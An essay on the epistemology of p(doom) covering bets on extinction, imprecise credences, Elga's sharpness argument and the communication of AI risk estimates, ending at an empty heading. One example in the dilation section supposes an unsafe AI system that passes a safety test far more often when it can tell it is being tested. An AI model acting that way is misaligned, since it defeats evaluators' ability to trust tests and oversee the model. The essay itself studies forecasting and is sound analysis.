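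It is hard to see the future of AI as a small world. The essay *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* compares two people at a poker table. One knows the game and does well to calculate the chance that her opponent holds a given hand. The other has never heard of playing cards, and would do better to ask someone for the rules than to assign credences within his confused picture and choose the action with the highest expected value. He doesn't need a credence about anybody's hand to decide to ask, even if, as a Bayesian might say, that decision is also a choice with an expected value.

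The social theorist Jon Elster questioned whether people should use a number just because someone got them to state it. An interviewer could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would think of acting on it. Cass Sunstein similarly argues that his two Labradors' behavior around cars and strangers reveals subjective probabilities, but that the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He asks what basis a Bayesian would have for putting the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10% rather than 20%, 40% or 60%.

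The dogs are a less convincing example than Norway, since a dog that has lived beside a busy road may have good grounds for its caution. Behavior can reveal a belief, but the way someone obtained the number doesn't show whether that belief is well supported. A Bayesian can also ask Elster what he would act on instead. If a decision depended on Norway in the year 3000, somebody would have to make it, and the political scientist's guess might be better than nothing. That is a reason to use the guess when there is no alternative, but not to trust it more than another political scientist's guess.

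### Choosing by criticism

In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast *Increments*, answer Alexander's five arguments and deny that sensible choices imply probabilities. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess and correct their mistakes. They find it insane that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "no idea", and answer his point about language by saying that his own usage cripples communication. They also quote the forecaster Michael Story, who recalls that a British government adviser found explanations more useful than forecasts during the pandemic. Officials can work out what to do about a virus from knowing how it spreads, but not from a predicted number of cases.

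Masrani had set out the alternative more fully in 2020, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a reply to an earlier post by Alexander. Alexander's post imagines NASA telling a president that a flying saucer will land within a day, and a president who refuses to do anything because he has no model of alien visits. Alexander says that a real president would put the military on alert but not the banana plantations, which implies a judgment about what the aliens are likely to do. Masrani replies that the president would think of several options, criticize each one, ask his advisers to do the same and choose whichever survived. People also invent new options in this process. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, they discussed part-time work and a leave of absence instead of comparing the expected utility of quitting and staying.

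Masrani is right that people often decide in this way, and that a calculation can't supply an option nobody has thought of. But the criticisms often contain judgments of likelihood. His president rejects the banana plan because it "won't accomplish anything", which assumes that the aliens are unlikely to want bananas. The president only needs to rank an attack as more likely than a request for fruit, and many sets of probabilities fit that ranking. So Alexander is right that the decision implies a judgment of likelihood, but Masrani is right that it doesn't imply a number.

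Criticism is less helpful when two options have both survived it and the choice depends on how large a risk is. A government deciding whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on AI safety may find serious objections to both. Masrani advises criticizing the options until only one remains, but a government may have to decide before then. He does not regard his method as a reason to ignore AI. He says he first decided to do nothing about it, then changed his mind because Eliezer Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticized that decision.

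Masrani also dismisses Dutch books because, he says, they apply only to ideally rational agents, who don't exist. This goes too far, because a real person who pays $1,020 for a guaranteed $1,000 still loses $20. He is more convincing when he says that a feeling of confidence need not come with a number.

### Bets that the winner cannot collect

If behavior reveals credences, bets on extinction should reveal p(doom). An ordinary bet doesn't work because a pessimist who wins can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by paying the pessimist in advance. He announced the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan sent $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before January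 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth then.

These terms would imply a probability of 50% if timing didn't matter, since Yudkowsky breaks even if he has to repay double the money half the time. But he has the money for 13 years. Caplan calls the bet mainly one that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on Caplan's announcement how the bet differed from any other loan. Another reader, Sam, pointed out that Yudkowsky might not repay, and that this risk was connected with his views about AI. A person who expects the world to end has less reason to save for a debt due afterward.

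We can put these factors together. Let r be the real interest rate, T the number of years and d the chance that the pessimist defaults even though the world survives. Caplan breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is

1 − (1 + r)ᵀ / (2(1 − d)).

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on January 1, 2030. The table gives the break-even chance of catastrophe for both bets, treating the second as lasting four years.

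| Real interest rate | Chance of default | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 0% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 0% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 2% | 20% | 19% | 32% |
| 4% | 20% | below 0% | 27% |

Where the figure is below zero, Caplan would lose money on average even if catastrophe were impossible. The shorter bet is more informative because interest has less time to accumulate. But at 2% interest and with no risk of default, his willingness to make it shows only that he puts the chance of catastrophe below 46%. This is consistent with his actual view that AI-driven extinction is a fanciful worry, but it would be equally consistent with an estimate of 30%.

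The pessimists' motives also make it harder to infer a probability from their bets. Yudkowsky explained in the comments on Caplan's announcement that he asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world because he had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his. He stressed that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. Colbourn had accepted an earlier bet in 2024, in which the other side paid €10,000 to a group campaigning to pause AI development. He said that his main motive was to show he was serious, and that banks wouldn't give him a mortgage because his income was irregular. Someone with those reasons might accept terms that were unfavorable by his own estimate of the odds.

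Caplan also remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of extinction by 2030. It is weaker against someone who puts the chance at 10%, since she would still expect to repay $1.22 for each dollar borrowed for four years at 8%.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made a bet that the winner can collect. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US real output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026)). If both sides care mainly about the money, MacAskill's side should put the chance above 20% and their opponents should put it below. This assumes that a dollar would be worth as much to them after explosive growth as without it. If everyone would be much richer, the winnings would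 matter less, and MacAskill's side would need a higher credence than that to make the bet worthwhile.

### Probability and value in the same choice

Extinction is an extreme case of this problem, because money is worth nothing afterward. Savage's method separates how likely a person thinks an event is from how much she cares about it by attaching the same prizes to every state of the world. No prize is worth the same to someone whether or not humanity has died out, so the axiom of stable tastes fails. An observer then sees only the combined effect of her credence and her values. Suppose she would pay at most $500 to eliminate this year's risk of extinction. If avoiding extinction is worth $5 million to her, she is acting as if the risk were 1 in 10,000. If it is worth $50 million, perhaps because she cares about future generations, the implied risk is 1 in 100,000.

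A Bayesian can try to measure the credence of someone who declines to state a number without using bets for money. He can ask her to imagine replacing the whole risk from AI with a single draw from an urn of 100 balls, in which a black ball means that everyone dies. She would presumably accept the exchange if none of the balls were black and refuse it if 90 were. The number of black balls at which she switches is her credence in percent, and because the stakes are the same on both sides, it doesn't depend on how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be. This is the best version of the measurement, but it still can't produce a number for someone who accepts the exchange at one black ball, refuses it at 30 and, after careful thought, has no preference at any number in between. Insisting that she must switch at some exact point assumes completeness, the axiom she rejects.

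So the reply shows that a number can describe the choices of anyone whose preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms. That makes the no-credence claim harder to defend. Many people who say they have no number would probably switch somewhere between one ball and 30 if pressed, and Bayesians can fairly ask the rest why their preferences should be allowed to have gaps. But the reply doesn't show that the number is warranted. One person could switch at one ball and another at 25 after reading the same evidence, and neither would be open to a Dutch book. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, de Finetti himself came to accept that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters when people sensibly disagree about a probability.

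Someone who refuses to state a probability can still commit herself to a claim about the risk through her choices. If, by her own values, a safety program is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1%, and a job at an AI company is acceptable only when the risk is below 0.1%, she can't consistently support the program and take the job on those grounds.

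## Can it be rational to hold a range and no single number?

Someone who would trade the whole risk from AI for an urn with one black ball in 100, but not for one with 30, can describe her view as "between 1% and 30%". If careful thought brings her no closer to a single figure, philosophers say that she has an imprecise credence. Bayesians object that a rational person's beliefs would be more precise. People who decline to state any number worry that even a range would overstate what they know.

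### A committee of probability functions

A probability function assigns a number to every statement a person has beliefs about, following the rules of probability. A Bayesian has one such function, while someone with an imprecise credence has a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled opinion where they disagree.

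Suppose the committee has three members, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.1%, 5% and 25%. All three think extinction less likely than heads on a fair coin, so she thinks so too. They disagree about whether it is more likely than rolling a six, which has a probability of about 17%. She therefore doesn't regard either event as more likely, or the two as equally likely.

A set of probability functions contains more information than a range. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone might put the chance of drawing black anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the same for yellow. But every function in the set puts the chance of drawing either black or yellow at exactly 2/3, which can't be worked out from the two ranges alone.

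Someone with an imprecise credence doesn't weight the probabilities in her range by how likely each is to be right. If she gave each of the three members a weight of one third, she could average their figures to get about 10%, and she would then be an ordinary Bayesian with a credence of 10%. She also differs from a person who has a definite credence but can't tell exactly what it is. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on this difference, and thought the interesting case was the person who has examined her beliefs clearly and found no definite number.

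Levi, James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all thought that holding a range and no single number can be the right response to evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view before attacking it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to appeal to. A much cleverer person with the same evidence would apparently be no better able to choose between 18% and 54%. Joyce concluded that people with such evidence should "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all".

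Bayesians can also represent thin evidence with a single credence, because a credence based on less evidence moves more easily when new evidence arrives. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Her credence in heads is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses her credence is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 0.505. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) uses this idea to explain why people feel clueless about the long-run effects of their actions. On this account, they have credences about those effects, but new evidence could easily change them.

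This probably describes many people who quote a p(doom) of 10% and would change it readily. However, it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the well-tested coin, since both bets have the same expected value. A fragile credence also needs a starting value, and the person who declines to give a number is asking what supports that value.

### Two bets and a missed five dollars

Adam Elga argued that a perfectly rational person always has a single credence, because there is no good rule for acting on a range. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one right after the other. She knows in advance that she will be offered both and that her opinion about rain won't change in between. On Bet A, she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. On Bet B, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not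 it rains.

If her credence in rain is p, the expected values in dollars are

A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

| Credence in rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 40% | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| 60% | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60%, and bet B at any credence above 40%. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a single credence never has reason to turn down both bets.

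Now suppose her range is 10% to 80%. Her committee is split on bet A, so many of the rules philosophers have proposed for acting on a range allow her to refuse it. They also allow her to refuse bet B. She can then end up with nothing, although she could see in advance that taking both would give her $5. This can happen only if her range extends below 40% and above 60%. With a range of exactly 40% to 60%, no member would expect either bet to lose money.

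Elga can adjust the bets to suit other ranges. The person in the earlier example would pay at most $20 for a ticket worth $1,000 if there is a blackout, and would sell one for no less than $200. She may turn down a chance to buy the ticket for $60 and then a chance to sell it for $100, although doing both would guarantee her $40. She misses that gain but loses nothing she had, so this is not a Dutch book.

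She could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of her range. With a midpoint of 45%, she would take both of Elga's bets. But she would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and if her evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45%, it seems too vague to support that price. She could instead let her range narrow whenever she acts, so that refusing bet A leaves her at 60% to 80% and willing to take bet B. But then putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain, even though her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

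A better reply is that she should consider the bets together, as Vicig and Seidenfeld recommend for bundles of tickets. In a July 2026 comment on *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that endorses Elga, Evan LaForge pointed out that someone who knows both bets are coming can choose A, B, both or neither. Taking both pays $5 more than taking neither, whether or not it rains, so she can rule out taking neither without any opinion about rain.

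Elga had anticipated something like this. He imagines that Sally, who cares only about money, has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. She could win or lose the same amounts on bet B if nobody had ever offered her bet A, and then she would have been free to refuse bet B. Elga asks why a bet she has already turned down should make any difference. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested that Sally can avoid the problem by taking bet A at the start, because refusing it risks ending up with neither bet. Vasco Grilo objected that a wide range is supposed to make bet A optional. St Jules answered that it does when bet A is the only bet. This seems right, and it requires Sally only to look ahead.

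In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument fails against people who judge each option by the lowest expected value that any committee member gives it. If Sally has taken bet A, she would also take bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, while the lowest expected value of bet A alone is −$5. If she has refused bet A, she would refuse bet B too and get nothing, because the lowest expected value of bet B is −$7.50. She can foresee these outcomes, so she takes both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also points out that a rule of this sort escapes the argument.

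Others deny that she has to take either bet. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets. Levi accepted that his own theory permits refusing both. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument, and asks readers to picture someone walking away from a guaranteed $5.

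Elga argues that a rational person has some single credence, but he leaves open that many different credences are rational on the same evidence. Even if he is right, his conclusion does little to help people decide which p(doom) to believe. Jim Buhler raised this problem with Grilo in the comments, asking why anyone should endorse one sharp number over the others if several are equally appropriate. Someone who says only that no particular number is warranted can accept Elga's whole argument.

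### Ranges that stay wide and ranges that grow

A person who says she has no idea how likely AI catastrophe is might adopt the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, but she could then never learn anything about it. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI will end in catastrophe as if it won't. She updates each probability in her range separately, so 1% becomes about 9% and 50% becomes about 91%. But 0.01% becomes only about 0.1%, and her range includes even lower starting points. Every probability between 0 and 1 is still reached from some starting point, so her range is still 0 to 1, and more evidence of the same kind won't narrow it.

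Walley accepted this result. He regarded complete ignorance as trivial and useless in practice, and observed that people who start close to it can still learn. For example, suppose all the members reason as if they had already watched two tosses of a coin, and disagree only about how many came up heads. Their credences in heads on the next toss range from 0 to 1. After 100 real tosses with 50 heads, they range from 50/102 to 52/102, or about 0.49 to 0.51.

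These members converge because they treat the tosses as repetitions of one process, but extinction has no repetitions. As with the skeptics and the worried experts, evidence to which all the members give the same weight moves the whole range without bringing their odds closer together. Some philosophers suggest dropping members that had assigned the evidence a very low probability, although someone would have to choose the cutoff.

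Anyone who wants to learn from future events therefore can't claim complete ignorance. She has to exclude some probabilities from the start, as Demis Hassabis does when he calls the risk non-negligible.

Evidence can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White described a case in 2010. A friend takes a fair coin and a statement about which you know nothing. He writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. He tosses the coin and it lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in the statement, which ranges from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing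 up.

White considered this absurd. You knew before the toss that you would end up with a range of 0 to 1 whatever you saw, so it seems you should have had that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a group of people who each have a different definite opinion about the statement. They all begin at 1/2 for heads, and after seeing the coin they disagree, though none of them has reasoned badly. If your evidence doesn't favor any of their opinions, your range should cover all of them.

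Dilation seems less strange when the evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator has a credence of exactly 1/2 that a new AI system is safe. Safe systems pass a certain test 90% of the time. Unsafe systems pass 95% of the time if they can tell it is a test and 30% of the time if they can't. She has no idea whether this system can tell. If it passes, her credence that it is safe becomes a range from 49% to 75%. If it fails, the range is 12.5% to 67%, with the top end that high because an unsafe system that recognized the test would rarely fail. Either result leaves her less definite than before, which seems reasonable given how little she knows about the test.

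Holding a range still has a practical drawback. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian can always expect free information to help with a decision, or at least to do no harm. People who hold ranges can't always expect this. Suppose you can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if White's coin lands heads. Without looking at the coin, you expect to gain $10. If you look first and then judge the ticket by its lowest expected value, which is now −$40, you turn it down. You would pay almost $10 not to look. Elga mentions this kind of result as a drawback of the one rule he concedes escapes his argument. It is a serious drawback for anyone overseeing AI, because an evaluator who followed the rule might sometimes prefer not to run a test.

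### Is a forced guess a belief?

In *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that it can be rational to hold a range. He considers whether a campaign to pause AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. A pause could give safety research and governments time to catch up, but it could also come too early to be useful or hold back only the careful developers. Suppose someone has thought hard about this and still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or raise it. If forced to guess, she would say that it lowers the risk. DiGiovanni argues that this guess isn't what she believes, because she made it only to satisfy the demand for an answer.

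Someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development would help may be undecided, or she may think it equally likely to help or not. A little new evidence can show which. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter in favor of a pause. Suppose she gives their opinion a little weight, and the number rises to 40,000. If her credence was exactly 50%, the extra signatures should raise it above 50%, and she should now think a pause would probably help. If she still can't say, her credence was never 50%. It may have been a range, such as 45% to 65%, which a little evidence can shift upward while leaving the lower end below 50%.

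A Bayesian might reply that a forecaster who holds a range surely finds some numbers in it more plausible than others, and should average them, using those feelings as weights. DiGiovanni answers that the weights would be as hard to justify as a single number. The forecaster can treat her hunch as one more piece of evidence, but it may not be strong enough to narrow the range to a point. Hunches can also mislead. In Philip Tetlock's early research, undergraduates' forecasts were less accurate than chance.

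Giving every number in the range the same weight doesn't help either, because there are different ways to do it and they give different averages. If all percentages between 0.1% and 25% count equally, the average is about 12.6%. If each doubling counts equally, so that the step from 1% to 2% has the same weight as the step from 10% to 20%, the average is about 4.5%. DiGiovanni illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters, but if all face areas are equally likely, only a quarter do.

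The strongest evidence against DiGiovanni is that precise forecasts work. He quotes Lewis, who argues that people beat chance when they give exact probabilities on hard geopolitical questions, and so have reason to trust similar guesses about which actions do good. DiGiovanni accepts that superforecasters would lose information if they replaced their numbers with very wide ranges, but he doubts that this tells us much about unprecedented events. Tetlock has written that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and in his research experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years out. There is hardly any evidence on how much of a forecaster's skill carries over to AI.

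DiGiovanni adds that decisions about the far future depend on many quantities, so moderate ranges combine into wide ones. If a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability between 40% and 60% given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe lies between about 2.6% and 13%. Estimating the probability of rare events also requires finer distinctions than anyone has tested. A forecaster whose estimates are informative to the nearest percentage point may be unable to tell 0.1% from 0.4%.

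These replies show that the record in geopolitics doesn't settle the right degree of precision, but they don't show that it should be low. Lewis could fairly say that a skill that works on every question we can check deserves some trust on the questions we can't. DiGiovanni has no record of successful ranges to offer in response.

A more direct objection is that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. Why 0.1% to 25%, and not 0.05% to 30%? DiGiovanni agrees that the ends have no exact justification. He thinks real beliefs have blurred edges, as the word "heap" does, and that anyone who wants to calculate with them has to draw a line somewhere. In his view, choosing a single number adds another arbitrary choice, because it also requires weighing conflicting considerations with no basis for the weights. In the comments on *Should you go with your best guess?*, one reader argued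 that deciding which probabilities are justified enough to include requires the same kind of judgment, and that it isn't clear what standard would settle it.

The objection is partly right, but how much it matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety program is worth its cost if the risk is above some threshold. With a range of 0.1% to 25%, moving the lower end to 0.05% changes nothing if the threshold is 0.01% or 5%. If the threshold is 0.08%, the change matters a great deal, because the range was entirely above the threshold and now falls on both sides of it. A single estimate of 5% has the same weakness when the threshold is near 5%. A range has this weakness at both ends, but the person who holds it doesn't have to pretend that her evidence settles the cases in between.

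Another commenter argued that a person's best guess matters when she has to choose between two options. DiGiovanni answers that she can choose on other grounds, such as a moral duty not to take part in serious wrongs. That works if the other grounds favor one option. If they don't, she may have only the guess to go on, and she will then act as if she believed it, even if she denies that she does.

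### Greaves and MacAskill on AI risk

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the case for reducing AI risk survives any plausible degree of imprecision. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they start from low figures, putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% over the coming century. They assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, which would lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on their most restricted estimate of how many people the future could contain, or a trillion lives on their main estimate.

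They grant that the evidence may support only a set of probability functions. But they think that work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000, on every function in any reasonable set. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of 0.1%, their restricted estimate would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.1, which is still a hundred times higher than 0.001. People who disagree about p(doom) by a factor of a thousand could therefore agree that the work is worthwhile.

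The weak point is the assumption that the spending helps. Greaves and MacAskill write that it would be too pessimistic to insist that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is a strong reply to a person with a single credence, since she only needs to think success somewhat more likely. With a range, however, every member of the committee has to think so. DiGiovanni collects reasons why some might not. For instance, research on controlling AI systems could speed up the race between companies more than it helps safety, and public tests of AI abilities could help companies improve their models more than they help regulators.

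Suppose that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, and that the committee's credences that it will work range from 45% to 65%. The expected value of spending $100 then ranges from 10 lives lost to 30 lives saved on the restricted estimate, and from 100 billion lost to 300 billion saved on the main estimate. Assuming more future lives increases both the expected loss and the expected gain, so the committee would still disagree about whether the spending does more good than harm.

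Greaves and MacAskill also point out that people who can't identify a good way to reduce the risk could pay for research to find one, or save the money until someone does. Their argument fails only if it is nearly certain that no worthwhile option exists now or will turn up later. DiGiovanni replies that research helps only if it answers the questions that determine whether an intervention does more good than harm, and those may be the ones nobody can answer. He also admits that he isn't confident our beliefs about a pause, or about his other examples, should be imprecise enough to affect what we do. Neither side has shown where the reasonable range ends, and it may well differ between projects. It is easier to imagine a lobbying campaign backfiring than a study of how to detect deception in AI models, although the study could backfire too.

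Wide ranges don't favor more familiar charities either. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied the same reasoning to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Saving lives may affect population growth, natural resources, wild animals and technology for centuries. He concluded that people who care equally about all these consequences can't say whether the foundation does more good than a charity that grants the wishes of sick children. DiGiovanni accepts this conclusion, but some philosophers treat it as a reason to reject ranges.

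### What "between 0.1% and 25%" rules out

A person who gives this range for extinction by AI has declined to give a single p(doom), but she has still committed herself to several judgments. She rejects both the one-in-a-million estimates at the bottom of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that extinction is likely. She thinks extinction by AI is hundreds of times more likely than death by lightning (1 in 300,000). She supports any measure that is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.05%, and opposes any that is worthwhile only above 40%. Her range doesn't settle whether to support a measure that is worthwhile only above 5%.

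She also has to defend these claims. The figures are close to the starting medians of the skeptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, but two groups' medians needn't mark the limits of what the evidence allows. She needs a reason for excluding 0.01%, just as a person who says 5% needs a reason for not saying 1%. Hers may be easier to find, since the evidence can count against extreme values without distinguishing 2% from 8%.

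The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes John Maynard Keynes's 1921 claim that no exercise of judgment can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument. Someone who took that view of AI catastrophe could decline to give even the ends of a range, but would then have no grounds for calling the risk "non-negligible" or "very low", as Hassabis and Sam Altman do.

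## Does stating a number mislead more than withholding it?

American intelligence officials have long avoided percentages for the same reason Demis Hassabis gave Lex Fridman. Mark Lowenthal warns in his textbook on intelligence that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US government, explained in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) quote both remarks and treat them as predictions about readers' behavior that experiments can test.

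Whether a number is well supported and whether it misleads are separate questions. A well-founded forecast of a 30% chance of rain misleads a listener who thinks it means rain over 30% of the city. But an unsupported p(doom) misleads nobody if everyone who hears it knows it is a guess. Declining to give a number can also mislead, because listeners still form some idea of the risk from whatever the speaker says instead.

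### Lina Khan's 15%

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15% on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023). She offered the figure as a sign of optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this bewildered experts. The two would want a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%, before calling anyone a techno-optimist.

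They take the episode as evidence that numbers fail even as a rough signal of concern. They argue that experts turn vague intuitions and fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague intuitions and fears. They would rather have experts drop the numbers and speak bluntly, as in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, though they strongly disagree with that statement.

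Khan's choice of words was less strange than it seemed, because the National Intelligence Council's guidelines divide probabilities into seven equal steps and 15% falls in the one called "very unlikely". Those terms describe only how likely an event is. Someone can correctly call a 15% chance of a plane crashing low and still refuse to board. Khan and the experts may have agreed that 15% is a fairly small probability but disagreed about whether a person who gives human extinction that probability is an optimist.

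The example also supports stating numbers. If Khan had told the hosts only that she was an optimist, the experts would probably have assumed she thought the danger negligible. Nobody would have noticed that her optimism allowed for a risk nearly as large as the chance of rolling a six. The figure didn't convey her meaning by itself, but it let other people see that they had misunderstood each other.

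### What a bare percentage leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people tend to find a risk more credible when somebody puts a number on it, because the probabilities they see usually come from a grounded method, such as one based on an insurer's records. Readers would ask for evidence if two computer scientists announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask in the debate about AI. This lapse is probably most common when the speaker is a famous scientist, because listeners may assume there is a calculation they haven't seen.

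A percentage also doesn't show how well supported it is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. Someone can be highly confident in a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but have almost no confidence in a 50% estimate that a ball drawn from an urn of unknown mixture will be red. The paper's three dimensions of confidence are the quality of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information would move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and judge that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the first two.

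A speaker can state confidence separately from probability, but readers may then confuse the two. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The assessment's main judgments used none of the probability terms listed in its guide. A reader would naturally conclude that the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely, when it may only have thought the evidence thinner.

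People also repeat probabilities without the question that was asked. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus forecast in which more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy. Someone who saw only the headline would have taken it for a forecast that machines would match people at everything.

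Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some people who work on AI safety state a high p(doom) to signal commitment to the cause. An outsider who takes such a figure for a forecast will misread it, but could also misread a refusal to give a figure if it was meant to show loyalty to a community of skeptics.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They hold policymakers responsible for not misusing forecasts, and want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each figure. They are most critical of surveys that ask researchers for a number and report the average, and think policymakers should ignore them. They object mainly to unexplained numbers, so their argument doesn't support withholding estimates.

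### "A fair chance of success"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told the president in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought people would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable. In 1977, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

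Sherman Kent, who directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had run into the same problem ten years before the invasion. His office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

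Larger experiments have found a similar problem among the public. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns numerical meanings to terms such as "very likely". Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning. If people read statements about AI in the same way, an expert who calls catastrophe "very unlikely" may alarm them more than intended.

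"Non-zero" and "possible" are vaguer than any of these terms. Listeners who already fear AI can take Hassabis's "non-zero" as an insider's warning, while others can take it as routine scientific caution. Vague comparisons have a similar defect. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", but even the best plan may still be likely to fail. Similarly, an AI company that describes its approach as the safest available doesn't say how safe it is.

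In his review of Kay and King's book for UnHerd, Tom Chivers objects to vague language mainly because it lets people escape blame. When pundits say something is likely and it doesn't happen, nobody can prove them wrong, because "likely" could have meant almost anything. If they gave numbers, they would have to see how often they are wrong. This argument is much weaker for extinction, since nobody will be able to score a numerical forecast either. But other people can still notice when a forecaster who gives figures changes their mind. If a laboratory's chief executive moved from 2% to 15% over a year, the public would learn something important, whereas "non-negligible" would describe both views.

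### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

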